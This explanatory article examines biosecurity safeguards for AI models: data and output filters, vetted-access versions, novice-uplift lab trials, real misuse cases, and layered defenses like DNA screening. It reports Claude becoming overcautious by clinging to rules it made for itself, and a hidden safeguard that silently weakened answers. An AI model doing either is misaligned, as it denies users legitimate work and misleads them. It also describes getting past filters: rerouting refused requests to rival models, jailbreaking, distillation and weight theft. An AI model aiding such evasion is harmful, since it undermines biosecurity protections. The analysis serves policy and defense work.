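Filters also burden some people outside biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the filters complicated independent tests of Fable 5. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It later exempted eligible business customers while it built a system to store the data on their own cloud infrastructure.

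### When the ability itself is missing

A data filter withholds the same material from every user, though it doesn't interrupt anyone using the model. The developer can't exempt a vetted virologist, because there is no version of the model trained on the removed data. Jerry Wei had this harm to science in mind when he argued against removing a broad range of biology.

Scientists can make up part of the loss by pasting papers into the prompt, since filtered models read unfamiliar text well. But this works only for papers they know they need. Specialists often want a model to point out something they have overlooked, which it can't do if it never learned the relevant information.

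Users may not even know that something is missing. In November 2026, some complained that Claude was "sabotaging" their machine learning research. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company doesn't weaken answers about AI research while people use the model (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). But he said it had limited some AI research skills during Fable 5.2's training, such as writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Fable 5.2 is about as capable as Opus 5.5 in those skills.

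Arbus didn't say how Anthropic had done this, so it may not have involved a data filter, but the effect on users is similar. Arbus attributed some of the complaints to ordinary mistakes and some to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. Someone who gets bad code can't easily tell either of these from a deliberate limit. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, a limit set in training presumably applies to vetted Mythos users as well.

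People had a reason to be suspicious, because when Fable 5 launched in June, it had a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers to some requests about advanced AI development. Critics felt that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic apologized within days and made these interventions visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An output filter can similarly show users when it blocks an answer, so they at least know to try another tool.

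### Two versions of one model

O'Brien and Anthropic have both tried to reduce how much filters limit legitimate users by offering vetted users a fuller version of the model, but they would use different methods to make the filtered and fuller versions.

Under O'Brien's plan, the developer would copy the filtered model before finishing it for general use, then train only the copy on the removed material and reserve it for registered specialists. O'Brien guessed that the general version might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. Fable and Mythos, by contrast, differ only in their filters.

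| | O'Brien's proposal | Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the versions | Training | Filters |
| What the public version knows | Little of the removed material | Everything the restricted version knows |
| What someone gets by jailbreaking the public version | Help from a less informed model | Help from the full model |
| What a thief gets by copying its weights | The filtered model | The full model |
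| Main extra cost | More training, and a second model to test and run | Building and updating the filters |

O'Brien's plan might also mean that fewer harmless requests from the public are blocked. If the general version really knows little about weapons, a dangerous request that gets past the filter does less damage, so the developer can use a looser output filter. With Fable, the filter has to stop the public from using abilities the model still has, so Anthropic has a strong reason to keep the filter strict.

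The advantage depends on whether the general version is much less dangerous. Nobody has published a test of this on a leading model, and Wei's doubts about data filters apply too. If the general version needs a strict output filter anyway, the developer has paid for a second model and gained little for its ordinary users. GRAM, with its removable groups of parameters, could make the second version cheaper.

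Either arrangement can greatly reduce false alarms, because they are concentrated among specialists. If vetted scientists accounted for 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms in the invented service, exempting them would leave 1,000. About one flag in 106 would then be right, instead of one in 530, assuming that none of the ten dangerous requests came from a vetted scientist.

### Who gets the fuller version

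When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that some biomedical researchers and companies could join an access program "in the coming weeks". On August 27, 11 weeks later, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants. In the same announcement, it offered free or discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists around the world, but limited biologists and chemists to Opus models.

The delay held back useful work, since molecular design is one of the areas that Fable's filter blocks. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 drug targets, nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic says is typical in the field. A company with access to such a model could save months of laboratory work compared with a competitor without it.

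Anthropic decides who gets access, and it also works on drug discovery itself. In June, its protein designers were already using Mythos 5, which sped up parts of their work about tenfold, while outside biologists' requests to Fable went to Opus. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organizations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own drug discovery programs. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has turned away a rival, but it has an interest in which other drug developers can use its best model. Its decisions would be easier to trust if an independent body heard appeals.

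Anthropic keeps broad discretion over a separate program that gives researchers free credits. Applications go through a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic's judging decisions are "final and binding". This is normal for a gift of credits, but it would be harder to accept if most serious work in a field came to depend on restricted models.

Anthropic developed the biology program in partnership with the US government, which provides some outside oversight but also ties scientists' access to national policy. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only US organizations had access to the model, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others, including international partners. A foreign laboratory studying an outbreak might need the model more than most American laboratories do. Small companies and independent researchers may also find it harder than university departments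 to prove who they are, even if their work is just as legitimate.

Vetting can also fail to keep dangerous people out. An approved scientist may have bad intentions or have their login stolen. Anthropic limits the damage by removing only the safeguards each group needs removed. Biologists who use Mythos 5.1, for example, get looser biology filters, but the cybersecurity filters stay on. Even so, contractors used Anthropic's models without biological weapons filters for 11 months, which shows how easily people can end up with access that nobody meant to give them.

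Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without any filter. A thief could take the weights of Fable and Mythos from any system that serves either version, and Fable is available through several companies' cloud services. O'Brien's fuller model would have far fewer users, so the developer could keep it on fewer machines and guard them more closely. But to train it, the developer would have to keep the documents that the filter had removed. Anyone who stole those documents and had the general version's weights would have the ideal material for training the missing knowledge back in.

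## Does blocking the model stop the harm?

How much harm a filter prevents depends on how many dangerous requests it catches, how much the model would have raised the blocked users' chances of causing harm, and whether they can get the same help elsewhere. A filter that catches every dangerous request can therefore prevent almost no harm, while one that misses some can still prevent a lot.

Suppose that a filter stops a share *b* of would-be attackers. Someone with the model's help succeeds with probability *p*, and someone who has to make do with the next best source succeeds with probability *q*. The filter then lowers the average chance of success by

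b(p − q).

Here are two filters with invented numbers:

| | Share stopped (b) | Success with the model (p) | Success with the next best source (q) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight filter, good substitutes | 99% | 2% | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| Leaky filter, poor substitutes | 50% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.75 points |

The leaky filter does over seven times as much good. Jailbreak tests measure only *b*. The uplift, which is the difference between *p* and *q*, is much harder to measure. It may also be small, because besides information an attacker needs things such as materials, equipment, practical skill, time and a way to avoid notice.

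### What novices gain

AI models help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts working without AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

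Nearly 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11 percent used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under its stricter protections, so the result is weak evidence about those protections.

The laboratory results look very different. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the trial whose outcome so many forecasters got wrong, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together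 resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

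Other measures suggest a modest benefit. More of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group finished one of the easier tasks about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers had the models' safety classifiers turned off. If unfiltered models barely helped these novices, even a perfect output filter would have prevented little in this setting.

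The trial's participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, so a real project would be harder. But many used the models poorly, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. A determined attacker would also have longer than the trial's eight weeks to improve. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), notes that four new leading models came out while it was running. The result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, but the co-author warns against treating it as a substitute for other evidence.

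### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the small effect is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in writing.

But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, re-examines the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. It focuses on choosing the right materials and method, a step that takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and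 12 of them succeeded.

This changes the estimate of how hard the bench work was. Counting only the people who chose correctly raises the success rate from 21 percent (12 of 56) to 41 percent (12 of 29). The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because those people may also have been better with their hands. But bad advice caused some of the apparent clumsiness, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also cope better with badly written questions. They haven't yet been tested with a new group of novices, so the size of the improvement at the bench is unknown.

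Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and call inexperience a weak defense. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Expert judgment takes years, but they think the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it. The trial is some evidence against their view, since more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, though it would be stronger evidence if the models had given better advice.

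No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR's author blames a shortage of people who can run such trials and wants a new trial every six months. Money isn't the main obstacle, as the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than a leading biology benchmark cost.

Trials with trained scientists would be even harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define for research nobody has done before, and the work needs closer oversight. Yet experts could gain more than novices, because they can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions. GovAI points out that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before.

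Policymakers meanwhile have to rely on weaker evidence. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon when they had a leading model. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey concluded that models could guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. None of this shows that a novice can carry out a plan. The laboratory trial is better evidence on that, but it is more than a year old.

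### Five cases from real use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The scientists or their suppliers had got round the company's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Research | What Anthropic's filter did |
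|---|---|
| A grant application to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on how certain viruses disable the immune response | Allowed it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
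| A catalog of venom components, with software to optimize them | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research program | Mostly allowed it |

News reports made the filter sound more effective than it was. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) both describe the research as blocked by Anthropic. In three of the five cases the filter let most or all of the work through, and Anthropic acted only later, by banning the accounts.

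Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it couldn't have known their intentions from their requests. Every project had a plausible benefit. Knowing how a virus adapts to mammals helps people spot a dangerous natural strain early, and toxins have become useful medicines. The work proposed in the grant application on the immune response was meant to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

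The company worried mostly about the context, which included a military institute, a hidden location, and a researcher who told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Even a scientist's honest account of a project might not reveal its purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons program believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A classifier that interpreted every word of a conversation correctly still could not determine the project's purpose, because the conversation doesn't contain that information.

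This is a serious problem for filters like Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which were built mainly to stop novices from re-creating known weapons. A novice has to ask for the basics, and those requests are fairly easy to recognize, but a trained scientist asks for help with statistics, a literature review or a grant application. Such a filter therefore stops the people who gained little in the laboratory trial and lets through people who could do much more with the help.

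The design made more sense when models couldn't do expert work. Scientists had little to gain from models then, and novices far outnumber virologists. Anthropic can no longer rule out that its models would meaningfully help experts, so Claude Fable 5 has broader filters. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer advanced biology help only through programs for vetted users.

That conclusion suits a company that already runs such a program, and outsiders can't check the cases behind it. It still follows from the problem, since vetting can supply context that a conversation lacks. But vetting relies on institutions to vouch for their staff, and in the military case the institution was a reason for concern. Vetting could also shut out a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of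 them ordinary civilian science.

### Where blocked users go

The same cases show that a request one model refuses can be sent to another. The military institute's grant application reached Claude through a reseller that served dozens of life scientists. The reseller treated Claude's refusals as a customer service problem and built a system that sent sensitive requests to a rival company's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

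The scientist studying the animal virus ended up using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards and were much less capable. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help. The filter didn't stop the project, but it moved this user from *p* to a lower *q* in the formula, a benefit that a count of blocked requests wouldn't measure.

Substitutes seem to be good enough for many cyberattacks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The report doesn't establish that filters drove these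 attackers away from better-guarded services, since they may have preferred the lower price.

Filters also offer less protection when attackers can choose among several services. If five companies each have a filter that stops 90 percent of attackers, and the filters fail independently, an attacker who tries all five has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting past at least one.

Open-weight models limit how long any of these filters can work. In late 2025, they trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. If the lag is nine months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January will reach open models by about October, and someone who can run one will no longer need to get past the closed model's filter. Developers of open models can try to remove the ability before release, but retraining has restored filtered knowledge in small models with little compute.

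The real delay could be longer or shorter than nine months, since general test scores don't measure how far open models lag in a particular branch of biology. Running a large model also takes hardware and some skill. Even a short delay is useful if governments and companies use it to strengthen other defenses.

Closed models may also help shorten the lag. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic first disclosed unauthorized distillation of Claude in February 2026, and by September it had disrupted further attempts by seven laboratories based in China. Its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. Distillation does not copy the original model's safeguards. An output filter that blocks every question about weapons could therefore still allow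 these abilities to be copied.

### Defenses outside the model

Because users can switch models, many analysts want safeguards that work whichever model an attacker uses. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) sorts the measures' aims into limiting access to information, limiting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring people from trying. Steph Guerra, RAND's lead author, told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", but that the threat calls for several layers of safeguards that reinforce one another.

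Screening DNA orders is the best-known way to limit access to materials. Many biology projects need custom-made DNA, which laboratories usually buy from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and it can also check who the customer is. An attacker faces the same check whether the design came from an open-weight model, a jailbroken service or a textbook. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) organizes possible safeguards by the project stage at which each would act, and its priorities include checks before DNA synthesis.

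Screening has the same weakness as data filters and classifiers, in that someone has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that fixed lists won't be enough once new organisms are relatively easy to design. It said this ability was considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems, though perhaps closer than it seems. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported using a biological model to design a virus not found in nature. The work took specialists, so it doesn't make such design easy, but it makes the warning more pressing.

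Different attackers also call for different measures. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports an analysis concluding that cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker but mostly wouldn't stop a state program. A state has its own laboratories and scientists, so other governments would have to deter it.

### When layers fail together

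Layers of defense look very effective if their failures are independent. If each layer lets through one attacker in ten, two layers let through one in 100, and three let through one in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of attackers can get past every layer for the same reason, perhaps because they work at a respected laboratory. Against everyone else, each layer fails independently about 5.3 percent of the time, so its overall failure rate is still one in ten. If *c* is the share of attackers who get past everything and *f* is the failure rate against the rest, the chance that all *n* layers fail is

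c + (1 − c)fⁿ.

| Layers | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 19 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 20 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 20 |

Adding layers beyond the second hardly helps. Someone who tested each layer separately would measure the same 10 percent failure rate in both situations and could overestimate the system's safety by a factor of 50 with three layers, or 500 with four.

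Shared weaknesses are easy to find. If a data filter, a classifier and a DNA screen all use the same experts' list of hazards, all three can miss a hazard left off that list. At Anthropic, the setting that left contractors' exchanges unfiltered disabled two layers at once. A failure of the model's safeguards could also make a failure at the DNA company more likely because, according to researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens, current models could help someone evade DNA-screening software.

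A mediocre second layer that fails for different reasons than the first can stop more attackers than a good one that fails in the same cases. Suppose an output filter misses 10 percent of attackers. A second classifier, trained on similar examples, might miss 80 percent of those, leaving 8 percent of all attackers. A DNA screen that misses 30 percent of attackers, independently of the filter, would leave only 3 percent.
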